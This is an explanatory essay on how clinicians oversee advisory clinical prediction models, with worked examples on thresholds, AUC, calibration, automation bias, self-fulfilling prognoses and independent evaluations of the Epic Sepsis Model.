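# Human oversight of clinical prediction models: the competence and communication skills clinicians need when a model only advises

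## Clinical prediction models and the clinicians who receive their output

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a present condition (a diagnostic model) or a future outcome (a prognostic model). *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis or diagnosis* gives examples of both. The Wells score estimates the risk that a patient admitted to hospital with a suspected deep vein thrombosis has one. QRISK3 estimates the risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, and British general practitioners use it widely when they discuss statins or lifestyle changes with patients.

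In most uses the output is advisory, so a clinician may accept, modify or disregard it. Human oversight of a model is supervision by a person who can understand its output, question it and depart from it. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* describes these models as augmenting clinical judgement without replacing it, and cites studies in which models gave more accurate and less variable estimates than people's subjective ones. The clinician may well be a worse estimator than the model, so it is not obvious when they should overrule it.

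Prediction models also differ from the chatbots that many people now associate with medical AI. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) separates predictive AI, which produces risk scores from clinical data, from generative AI such as large language models, which are trained on text and produce written answers. A written diagnosis is either right or wrong for a given patient, but one patient's outcome cannot prove a predicted risk of 30% right or wrong. This is much of the reason prediction models are hard to supervise.

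### From a patient's data to an alert

Clift (2025), in *How Outcome Prediction Could Aid Clinical Practice*, describes a model as inputs, called predictors, which pass through a risk "engine" to produce an output. In the commonest engine, logistic regression, the calculation is a single line:

p = 1 / (1 + e^-(b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ... + bkxk))

Each x is the patient's value for one predictor, such as their age, or 1 if a symptom is present and 0 if it is absent. Each b is the weight the model gives that predictor, and b0 is a constant that the sum starts from. The sum in the inner brackets can be any number, positive or negative, and the rest of the formula converts it to a probability p between 0 and 1, with a sum of zero giving 50%.

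*Prediction of intracranial findings on CT-scans by alternative modelling techniques* reports the weights of a model for patients with head injuries. The constant is -4.77. Vomiting adds 0.88, loss of consciousness 0.60, a fall as the cause of the injury 0.55, and each decade of age above 16 adds 0.17. A 46-year-old who fell, lost consciousness and vomited, and has no other risk factors, scores -4.77 + 0.88 + 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.51 = -2.23, which corresponds to a probability of about 10% that the scan will show an injury inside the skull. If the same patient also has a skull fracture, which adds 2.34, the score rises to 0.11 and the probability to about 53%.

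Developers obtain a model's weights by fitting its formula to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The weights describe which features went together with the outcome in those records, and Clift warns that anyone can read a weight as a causal effect only in very specific circumstances. The head-injury model gives coumarins, a class of anticoagulant drugs, a weight of 0.87. If a doctor unticks the coumarins box, the estimate falls, but the fall does not show how stopping the drug would affect the patient.

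Machine-learning models put something more complicated in place of the weighted sum, but what comes out is still a number between 0 and 1. To get from that number to an alert, someone has to choose a threshold, a level of risk at or above which the software flags the patient. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, argue that the data alone cannot supply it, because the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For a perfectly calibrated model (one whose predicted risks match what happens) they set it at

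t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + benefit of a correct alarm).

Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They suppose that 95 of 100 women with a missed cancer die or suffer severe harm, compared with 15 of 100 whose cancer is detected, and that needless surgery severely harms 5 of 100 women with a benign tumour. Detecting cancer in 100 women therefore spares 80 of them death or severe harm, and the risk threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Operating on 100 women with a predicted risk of 6% would severely harm about 4.7 of the 94 without cancer and spare about 4.8 of the six with cancer death or severe harm, so the harm and benefit would be roughly equal.

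On the same data, the threshold that minimises the number of wrong classifications is 31%, because this method gives a needless operation and a missed cancer equal weight. Other developers start from the errors they are willing to tolerate. *Development of a gastric cancer risk calculator* requires the model to catch at least 90% of cancers, then selects the cut-off with the fewest false alarms. Every alert reflects somebody's judgement about acceptable harm, but the clinician who receives it usually isn't told how the threshold was chosen.

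### How often an alert is right

Discrimination and calibration describe a model before anyone has chosen a threshold. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Researchers usually report it as the area under the curve (AUC), which for these models is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. *Beyond AUC* explains that 0.5 means no ability to tell the two apart and 1.0 means perfect separation. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Clift gives the example of checking whether 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the event.

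A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still give inaccurate risk estimates. If a programming error halved every estimate, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient whose risk was 40% would be told it was 20%. The error may not matter much when a clinician is deciding whom to see first, but it matters a great deal when discussing surgery with a patient.

The remaining measures need a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the outcome. Raising the threshold generally lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, so a vendor's sensitivity figure is of little use to a buyer without its threshold. When Wynants and colleagues raise the ADNEX threshold from 6% to 50%,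 sensitivity drops from 98% to 76% and specificity rises from 61% to 90%.

An invented example shows why the positive predictive value is the figure a clinician on the ward notices. Of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
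| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model flags 80% of the 50 patients who develop sepsis, which is 40 patients, and misses 10. It also flags 10% of the 950 who don't, which is 95. Of the 135 alerts, only 40, or about 30%, are correct. Most are false because patients without sepsis so outnumber those with it that even a 10% error rate produces more false alerts than true ones. An alert still raises a patient's estimated risk from the ward average of 5% to about 30%. The absence of an alert lowers it to about 1% (10 of 865) but does not rule sepsis out.

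The 30% figure depends on how common sepsis is on this ward as well as on the model. With the same sensitivity and specificity on a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, there would be 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so two in three alerts would be right. If only 10 patients developed it, about one in thirteen would be. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* notes that predictive values depend on how common the disease is. It also cautions about overall accuracy, and the example supports this. On this ward, the model classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a program that never raised an alert would classify 950 correctly but miss every patient who develops sepsis.

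In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of deaths in neurological intensive care, nearly 70% of the patients whom the model classed as high risk survived to discharge. A doctor who took "high risk" to mean "will probably die" would therefore be wrong about most of them. The paper warns that such predictions could contribute to premature pessimism, and that nobody should use the high-risk threshold to trigger the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment.

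### What a probability leaves open

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest that a doctor could explain a five-year risk of death of 0.3 by telling the patient that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model leads us to expect 70 to be alive at five years and 30 to have died. The model cannot show which group the patient will be in. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* goes further and argues that an estimate of 11% describes only a group of 100 people who share the same risk factors, not the chance that this particular person will fall ill.

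The nineteenth-century logician John Venn, quoted in *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*, observed that every individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. A prediction model uses one class, the people who match the patient on its predictors. Suppose that 100 patients all have a predicted risk of 10% and that 10 of them have the outcome. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 have just finished chemotherapy, which the model does not take as an input, and that 6 of the 10 events occur among those 20. The risk is then 30% in the chemotherapy group and 5% among the other 80. The 10% estimate is accurate for the 100 patients as a group, but a doctor who knows that a patient has just finished chemotherapy is right to treat that patient's risk as 30%. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* distinguishes moderate calibration, which requires the estimate to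 hold among all patients who receive the same predicted risk, from strong calibration, which requires it to hold for every combination of characteristics.

The best reason for a clinician to depart from a model's estimate is a fact about the patient that the model lacks and that changes the risk. A general sense that the patient is not a statistic isn't enough, because that is true of every patient with the same estimate.

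The estimate itself is also uncertain. Riley and colleagues built two versions of a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from 500. For one patient, the version built from 500 gave a risk of 24%, with a 95% uncertainty interval of about 8% to 58%. Most models show only the single figure, so a clinician cannot tell from the display whether it is based on a lot of data or very little.

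### Two meanings of "optional"

People who call a prediction model optional may mean that clinicians can choose whether to consult it, or that they can depart from its output. A clinician can have one of these freedoms without the other. CRASH, a model for patients with traumatic brain injury, has a web page where a doctor can enter the patient's details, and a doctor who does not want the estimate need never see it. A sepsis model inside the electronic health record may run on every patient and display its alerts automatically. The doctor then has no choice about receiving the output but can still decide against it. Conversely, a department could let each doctor choose whether to use a chest-pain score but require admission once a score passes the cut-off.

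Clinicians who can choose whether to consult a model need to know when it suits the patient at hand. To decide whether to depart from its output, they have to weigh that output against everything else they know, often in a hurry, and departing from it may take extra work. In the simulated prescribing system in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), users could override an alert but had to give a reason.

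A model's use is advisory if a clinician decides what happens next, even if software calculates the risk automatically. It becomes automatic when the output triggers an action without that decision, as when a booking system cancels the follow-up appointments of everyone whose predicted risk is under 2%. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether the usual description, that these systems advise and professionals then decide, will hold in a busy emergency department. If a doctor nearly always follows the model's suggestions, its use is close to automatic even though it is officially advisory.

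### Following too readily and not readily enough

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice while discounting evidence against it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, note that most research finds better overall performance with decision support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces. Lyell and colleagues describe two forms. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice, for example by withholding a safe medicine because of a mistaken alert. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because no alert flagged it, for example by prescribing a harmful drug.

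Both errors can happen on the invented sepsis ward. A doctor makes the first by starting antibiotics because of an alert, although the chart shows that steroids explain the raised white cell count. A doctor makes the second when a nurse reports that a patient is confused and breathing fast, and the doctor waits because there is no alert, even though the patient may be one of the ten. Seniority offers only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that experience weakened the effect among radiologists but did not remove it.

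Under-reliance is the opposite failing, disregarding a model's output when following it would have led to a better decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define it as rejecting correct advice. That definition suits a system that names a diagnosis better than one that gives a probability, because whether a patient with a 30% risk falls ill does not show whether the estimate was correct. A fairer test is whether ignoring the model would lead to worse decisions over many patients. A doctor on the sepsis ward who dismissed every alert would be right 95 times out of 135 and would probably feel vindicated most weeks, but would also dismiss 40 alerts for patients who did develop sepsis. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, participants described colleagues who resist algorithmic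 support even when it works, because they want the right answer to come from their own knowledge.

Overriding a model's advice can be good or bad judgement, and so can agreeing with it, depending on what the clinician knew and how well the model performs on similar patients.

### Bringing the estimate to the patient

Sometimes the estimate has to go further than the clinician. Patient-centred communication is conversation that draws out the patient's understanding, needs and values and fits the information to them. The need for it is plain from *‘People like you?’*, an interview study of people with high blood pressure. Around half doubted that a risk tool could apply to them personally, and several pointed to the number of people who would fall ill and said that they would be among them. A doctor who shows such a patient the chart, asks what he makes of it and hears "I'd be one of those"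 has learned that the figure did not get across as a probability, and can try again. (How best to word a risk is a question with its own research.)

Part of a clinician's work is finding out how much a patient wants to know. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told Riley and colleagues about a consultant who had spoken of a "70% chance of survival". The group member now wondered how reliable that figure had been and thought that knowing its uncertainty might have changed the treatment, but accepted that other families may prefer not to hear about the uncertainty.

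In shared decision-making, clinician and patient choose together, using the evidence and the patient's preferences. This requires a real choice, whereas patient-centred communication matters even when only one treatment is available. The threshold that matters is the patient's own, so two patients with the same model output may decide differently. Riley and colleagues describe a man whose estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an uncertainty interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he might reasonably decide against a biopsy. A healthy man of 40 with the same result might worry about the upper end of the interval and ask for more tests.

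To discuss risk with a patient, a clinician needs the estimated risk itself. Wynants and colleagues accept that risk groups tied to a recommended action work better in emergencies, when there may be no time to deliberate. Elsewhere, they argue, sorting patients into groups discards information. If the threshold is 31%, a woman with a 30% risk of cancer may be labelled "low risk", and a doctor who sees only the label cannot tell her that about 30 in 100 women like her turn out to have a malignant tumour.

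## The argument that predictions should stay optional

Most writers on medical ethics hold that a model should support a clinician's decision, never make it. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, call this view a consensus and know of nobody who wants to require doctors to follow a model's recommendations. The view usually rests on four premises: models leave out facts about the patient, they cannot weigh what the patient values, they can be wrong without anyone noticing, and they cannot be held responsible for the result. These premises do not all justify the same freedom for clinicians to depart from a model. The argument must also account for seventy years of evidence that people who depart from formulas tend to predict worse.

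### Facts, values and responsibility

A surgeon can see facts that a prediction model lacks. After a surgeon removes part of the bowel and joins the ends, the join may leak, and developers have built models that estimate this risk. Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues point out in *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* (2025) that such a model may advise against an operation based on general trends, while the surgeon can see the tension on the join and its blood supply. Funer and Wiesing add that a model cannot take into account anything that nobody measured or recorded.

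Some authors draw a broader conclusion from the same premise. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, accept that a model can estimate one patient's risk, but argue that population statistics cannot supply the certainty that a decision about one person often demands. That is true, but neither can a doctor's experience, which also comes from other patients. Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care*, go further and claim that, for a single case, there is no objective difference between a predicted mortality of 10% and one of 90%. This is hard to accept, because anyone offered two operations with those risks would choose the one with 10% mortality and would be right to, even though a patient might survive either.

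Even a model with every relevant fact would not settle questions of value. Beil and colleagues note that some patients rank quality of life above extending life by any means. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 cardiologists and 20 patients about ARGUS, an algorithm meant to identify people with chest complaints who do not need a heart scan. Seven of the cardiologists and ten of the patients worried that people with symptoms would want the scan for reassurance whatever the algorithm advised. A patient who asks for the scan may accept the algorithm's estimate but find a small remaining risk harder to live with than a scan. Better data will not weaken this premise about values, but the premise mainly protects the patient's freedom. Funer and Wiesing insist that patients may decide against all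 rational advice, while doctors have no comparable right to be arbitrary.

Ten of the 11 cardiologists and 11 of the 20 patients thought the clinician should remain fully responsible for a decision made with ARGUS. One cardiologist added that doctors could no longer be responsible if strict directives prescribed one action for a score above 6 and another for a score below it, because they would be in a "straitjacket". Legal responsibility is a separate question. The cardiologist is right that responsibility needs control, but this doesn't show that doctors should have the control. A hospital could impose the rule and take responsibility for the results. To conclude that the doctor at the bedside must be free to decide, one must also believe that the doctor will decide better than the rule would.

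### Predictions that make themselves come true

The least familiar of the four premises is that models can be wrong without anyone noticing. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old whose heart stops. Doctors restart it, but he stays in a coma, and tests suggest severe brain damage. The doctors and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can find out, because only his recovery would have proved it.

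Suppose a model makes the prognosis. In this invented example, it predicts death for 100 patients like Hans, 20 of whom would survive if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, and all 100 die. Auditors find that every prediction was correct, although only 80 would have been if treatment had continued. If the developers then refit the model to these records, it will rate the next such patient's risk even higher.

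Something like this could be happening in intensive care even without a model. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* reports that withdrawal of treatment after a poor neurological prognosis is the most common cause of death among these patients. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, 38 experts reviewed 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, and believed that 913 of them had a chance of recovery. Those chances may have been small, and the experts were estimating something nobody could observe.

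There is also evidence on the other side. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* found no unexpected late recovery among patients who had stayed on treatment despite poor findings. The study hospital combined several kinds of test and usually waited at least seven days, so the result may not hold where doctors decide sooner.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can do harm and still appear to perform well. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours, which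 kill sooner, also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited from it.

A hypothetical example shows how a model's AUC can rise when its use harms patients. Suppose that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. While everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. When the centre stops treating the fast group, only 20 of that group survive six months. With ties counted as half, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model's discrimination improves even though 20 more people die within six months. The 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues reports simulated cases in which the AUC of a harmful model also rose by more than 0.1.

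A falling AUC is no more reliable as a sign of harm. What a change means depends on whom doctors treated before they had the model and whom they treat now:

| Before the model | With the model, doctors treat only | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone treated | patients with a good predicted outcome | harmful | beneficial |
| Nobody treated | patients with a good predicted outcome | beneficial | harmful |
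| Everyone treated | patients at high risk | beneficial | harmful |
| Nobody treated | patients at high risk | harmful | beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. As an example for the bottom row, doctors might start giving a preventive drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, these patients have fewer heart attacks, so their outcomes look more like everybody else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then withdraw a model that was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

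Calibration has the same problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatment, it was useless for that choice. If patients with a predicted risk of 40% receive an effective treatment because of the prediction, fewer than 40% of them should have the event. If 40% still have it, using the prediction did not lower their risk.

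The proofs assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature. Real wards are more complicated, so nobody should use the table to judge an actual model. But it does show that a model can remain accurate and still do harm.

Acting on a prediction can also cause nonfatal harm, such as a slower recovery. In pharmaphorum's *Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea*, Ewen Harrison, a specialist in medical informatics at Edinburgh, imagines a tool that predicts recovery after knee replacement. Intensive rehabilitation is scarce, so the hospital gives it mainly to patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and less encouragement, so they recover more slowly, which makes the tool's predictions seem accurate.

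Leaving the decision with the doctor gives patients only limited protection from self-fulfilling predictions. The cardiac-arrest studies examined prognoses made by doctors who were already free to decide. Doctors also cannot learn from experience that a prediction was wrong, because each time they stop treatment, the outcome appears to confirm it. It would help to know how doctors treated the patients in the model's data and whether anyone has tested how acting on its predictions affects patients.

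### Conditions for a freedom that serves the patient

Funer and Wiesing defend the doctor's freedom to decide, but only as a means to better care. Patients have autonomy because their lives are their own, whereas doctors have it because general rules cannot cover every patient's circumstances, so some discretion leads to better care. If something else serves patients better, that discretion can shrink. They conclude that a doctor has no right to ignore a tool that demonstrably leads to better decisions for patients. But the doctor has a right, and sometimes a duty, to depart from the tool's recommendation when there are arguments that the recommendation is not the best for a particular patient.

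Funer and Wiesing argue that doctors are only free to reject a tool's recommendation if they have information, competence and voluntariness. Doctors need information about the data behind the tool and the evidence that it benefits patients. They don't have to understand how it reached each recommendation, since medicine already uses treatments that trials have shown to work without explaining why, but an explanation can help a doctor notice that a patient belongs to a group for which the tool works poorly. Competence includes understanding what goes into the tool, knowing which task it is for, following its results over time and explaining all this to a patient. Voluntariness depends on the employer, because a doctor with too little time to review a recommendation isn't free to reject it. Fear of the legal consequences can also turn advice into what they call "quasi-commands".

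Beil and colleagues reach similar conclusions for intensive care. They think that sharing the decision with patients, or with relatives who speak for them, guarantees human oversight of a prognostic model. "Guarantees" is too strong. Hans's family shared in the decision about him, but nothing they could have said would have exposed a mistaken prognosis. Families also have little left to decide if they are told only that recovery is hopeless.

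Their other proposals address this better. They want hospitals to train staff to evaluate and supervise the models and to discuss possible errors with patients and families. They suggest seeking further human opinion, for instance at a meeting of several specialties, when staff and model disagree. If doctor and family cannot agree on how to act on a probability, they recommend a period of observation to collect more data on that patient. For someone like Hans, this period may matter most, because it gives staff time to discover that a prediction was wrong.

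### The case for following the formula

The opposing case began in psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with formulas as ways of making forecasts from information about a person. He found about 20 studies that had tried both, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Formulas kept their advantage even over more experienced clinicians. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview. This counts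 against the premise about missing facts, because one would expect clinicians to learn in an interview what a formula lacks.

One important reason for the result is that a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer when it gets the same facts. But Brown, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding clinical prediction models as ‘innovations’*, summarize the medical evidence as showing that prediction models outperform clinicians "often, but not uniformly". They cite coronary bypass surgery, where clinicians significantly overestimated deaths and time in intensive care compared with a model.

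Meehl himself accepted that clinicians must sometimes overrule a formula. If an equation puts the probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should disregard the equation. But few exceptions are as clear-cut as a broken leg, which anyone can verify and which almost settles whether he will go. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and end up less accurate than if they had always followed it.

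A threshold shows how strong an exception has to be to justify overriding a model. Suppose ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, puts a woman's risk of cancer at 30%, well above its threshold of about 6%. Her doctor notices something that ADNEX does not use and that is five times as common in women with benign tumours as in women with cancer. Dividing her odds of cancer by five changes them from 3 to 7 to 3 to 35, a risk of about 8%, which is still above the threshold. The finding would have to be about seven times as common in benign cases to change the decision, and even that assumes that the model's predictors do not already partly reflect it. Overriding the model can therefore be a mistake even when it has missed something relevant.

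In 2014, Brown and colleagues surveyed family-medicine trainers and trainees in north-west England, and 90 of the 138 respondents believed that family physicians could regularly outperform a prediction model. This is weak evidence about the profession, because only 14.4% of those invited replied, the question was about family physicians in general, and nobody tested the belief. The survey does show that confidence in clinical judgement can coexist with a wish for help, since 125 of the 138 also wanted more training in understanding and communicating model outputs.

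The focus groups in the same study show how doctors override models in practice. A trainee described elderly, immobile patients with chronically swollen legs who would always score 3 on the Wells score for deep vein thrombosis. Both legs look the same and the trainee is sure there is no clot, so he or she leaves the score out of the notes. This may be a broken-leg case, because a long-standing condition explains the signs that the score counts, but the notes don't show that the score was overridden. Other participants said that when a model contradicted their opinion about a referral, they often did not pass on its result unless they could explain the discrepancy. If doctors record a model's output mainly when they agree with it, nobody can later count how often they were right to disagree.

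### Physicians and models working together

If models and clinicians have different strengths, they should do better together than either does alone. The most discussed recent tests of this used large language models that gave diagnostic advice on written cases, so they are only indirect evidence about prediction models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with GPT-4 and conventional resources or with conventional resources alone. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

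Later trials are more encouraging. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), from the same group, tested 92 physicians on managing patients instead of diagnosing them. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about as well as the model alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the clinician and the model each assessed a case, and the model then described where they agreed and differed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the model's assessment came before their own and 82% when it came after, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either assisted group.

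The assisted physicians did not clearly beat the model alone in any of these trials, as one would expect them to if human judgement reliably caught its errors. But someone had already examined each patient and written up the findings, so the physicians and the model had the same information. The trials therefore could not test the premise that a clinician has facts the model lacks. They also used models of the GPT-4 generation, and newer models may widen the gap or change how physicians use the advice.

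A popular reply is to treat AI as a second opinion, so that the doctor stays in charge but still uses the model. Drogt and colleagues interviewed prospective users of ARGUS in 2020 and 2021, and eight of the 11 cardiologists and 12 of the 20 patients saw clarifying or verifying the doctor's own analysis as a benefit. But the interviews also suggest how this could go wrong. Five cardiologists questioned whether they would have time for the tool and suggested they would use it only when unsure. Some said they would trust it if it confirmed their intuition. A doctor who consults the model only when in doubt, and believes it only when it agrees, will not learn from it about mistakes they made confidently. Drogt and colleagues warn that this kind of confirmation bias can be as dangerous as automation bias.

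Beil and colleagues note that one can ask a person to justify a conclusion, but that no comparable arrangement yet existed for AI systems. A model's prediction also may not be independent of the doctor's judgment. If doctors have long missed heart disease in women, the records may contain the same omission, and a model built from them could match the doctor's conclusion because it repeats the same mistake. Agreement between the doctor and the model is then weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors who examined the patient separately.

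A model's prediction is most like a second opinion when the doctor has already formed a first one. Ben Hmido and colleagues recommend that clinicians develop and document their own impression alongside the model's prediction. The doctor can then compare the two, and a disagreement is a reason to re-examine the patient or consult a colleague. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between seeing the model's output first and seeing it second, so the benefit may come more from setting out the disagreement than from the order.

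### Which freedom the argument supports

The case for letting doctors choose whether to consult a model is weak once a trial has shown that using it helps patients. Doctors who consult it can still allow for facts it lacks, ask what the patient wants and take responsibility for the decision. The time this takes is a fair objection in a ten-minute appointment, but a good trial would take it into account. Until a trial has shown a benefit, doctors should be free not to consult the model, even if it has a high AUC, because accurate predictions don't necessarily help patients. Where a prediction could lead doctors to withhold treatment, even optional use may be too permissive, because a doctor who follows the prediction can bring about the outcome it predicts.

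The freedom to depart from a model's output has much better support. That support is strongest when the decision depends on the patient's values, and in those cases the doctor usually isn't disputing the prediction. Given the evidence from Meehl onwards, a doctor who thinks the estimate itself is wrong needs a specific reason, either a fact the model lacks that could move the patient across the threshold or grounds for thinking that the model was built on quite different patients. A hunch is not enough, but it is a good reason to look for such a fact.

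Hospitals could test whether overrides help patients by having doctors record the model's estimate, their own decision and their reason before anyone knows the outcome. Comparing the results would take care, since an override usually changes the treatment as well. Hospitals would learn nothing from these records about patients like Hans, whose treatment stopped because everyone agreed with the prognosis.

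## Judging what a sepsis alert is worth

A doctor who is free to override an alert still has to decide how much to believe it. The Epic Sepsis Model is a good test case, because hundreds of American hospitals have used it and researchers have evaluated it independently several times. The model runs inside the electronic health record software that Epic Systems sells. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record. The first version, which Epic released in 2018, is a form of logistic regression, and its predictors include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider sepsis. According to Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*, clinicians can also hover to see which parameters the model uses.

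### Eight alerts for each case of sepsis

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. An alert required a score of 6, and at that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

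| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was therefore 33% and the positive predictive value 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An alert raised a patient's estimated risk from about 7% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to about 5%.

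A correct alert is of limited use if the patient is already getting treatment. Of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The alert might therefore have changed treatment for one in every 38 patients it flagged, with or without sepsis. Those 183 patients were 7% of all sepsis cases, a figure that Fosset and colleagues mistakenly describe as the share of sepsis cases the model identified.

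Epic saw the 183 patients as a benefit. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the model is meant to find patients clinicians might otherwise miss, and that each hospital must choose its own threshold. Both points are fair, but changing the threshold can't make up for an AUC of 0.63.

Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. One of the researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

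### When the doctor's orders come first

An alert can speed up treatment only if it arrives before the doctor has acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. They then measured the first version's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

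| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis, which is no higher than the rate among all patients, so an alert at that stage didn't help the doctor tell who would have sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors placed the first order before the patient met the criteria.

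Jenna Wiens, one of the study's authors, suggested in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicion. For example, a doctor might see that a patient is feverish and confused, suspect sepsis, and order a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the record. Patients on antibiotics had sepsis more often than others in the data Epic used to develop the model, so the patient's next score rises and an alert appears. The doctor takes the alert as confirmation, although the doctor's own orders triggered it.

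An invented example shows how such a model can look accurate and still be useless. On a ward of 1,000 patients, doctors suspect sepsis in 100 and order antibiotics for all of them. Of these, 40 have sepsis, as do 10 of the other 900. A program that raised an alert after every antibiotic order would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 94% and a positive predictive value of 40%, which would look impressive in a validation study. But it would miss all 10 patients the doctors had missed. The 100 suspected patients would have a 40% risk with or without the alert, so the doctors would learn nothing about them either.

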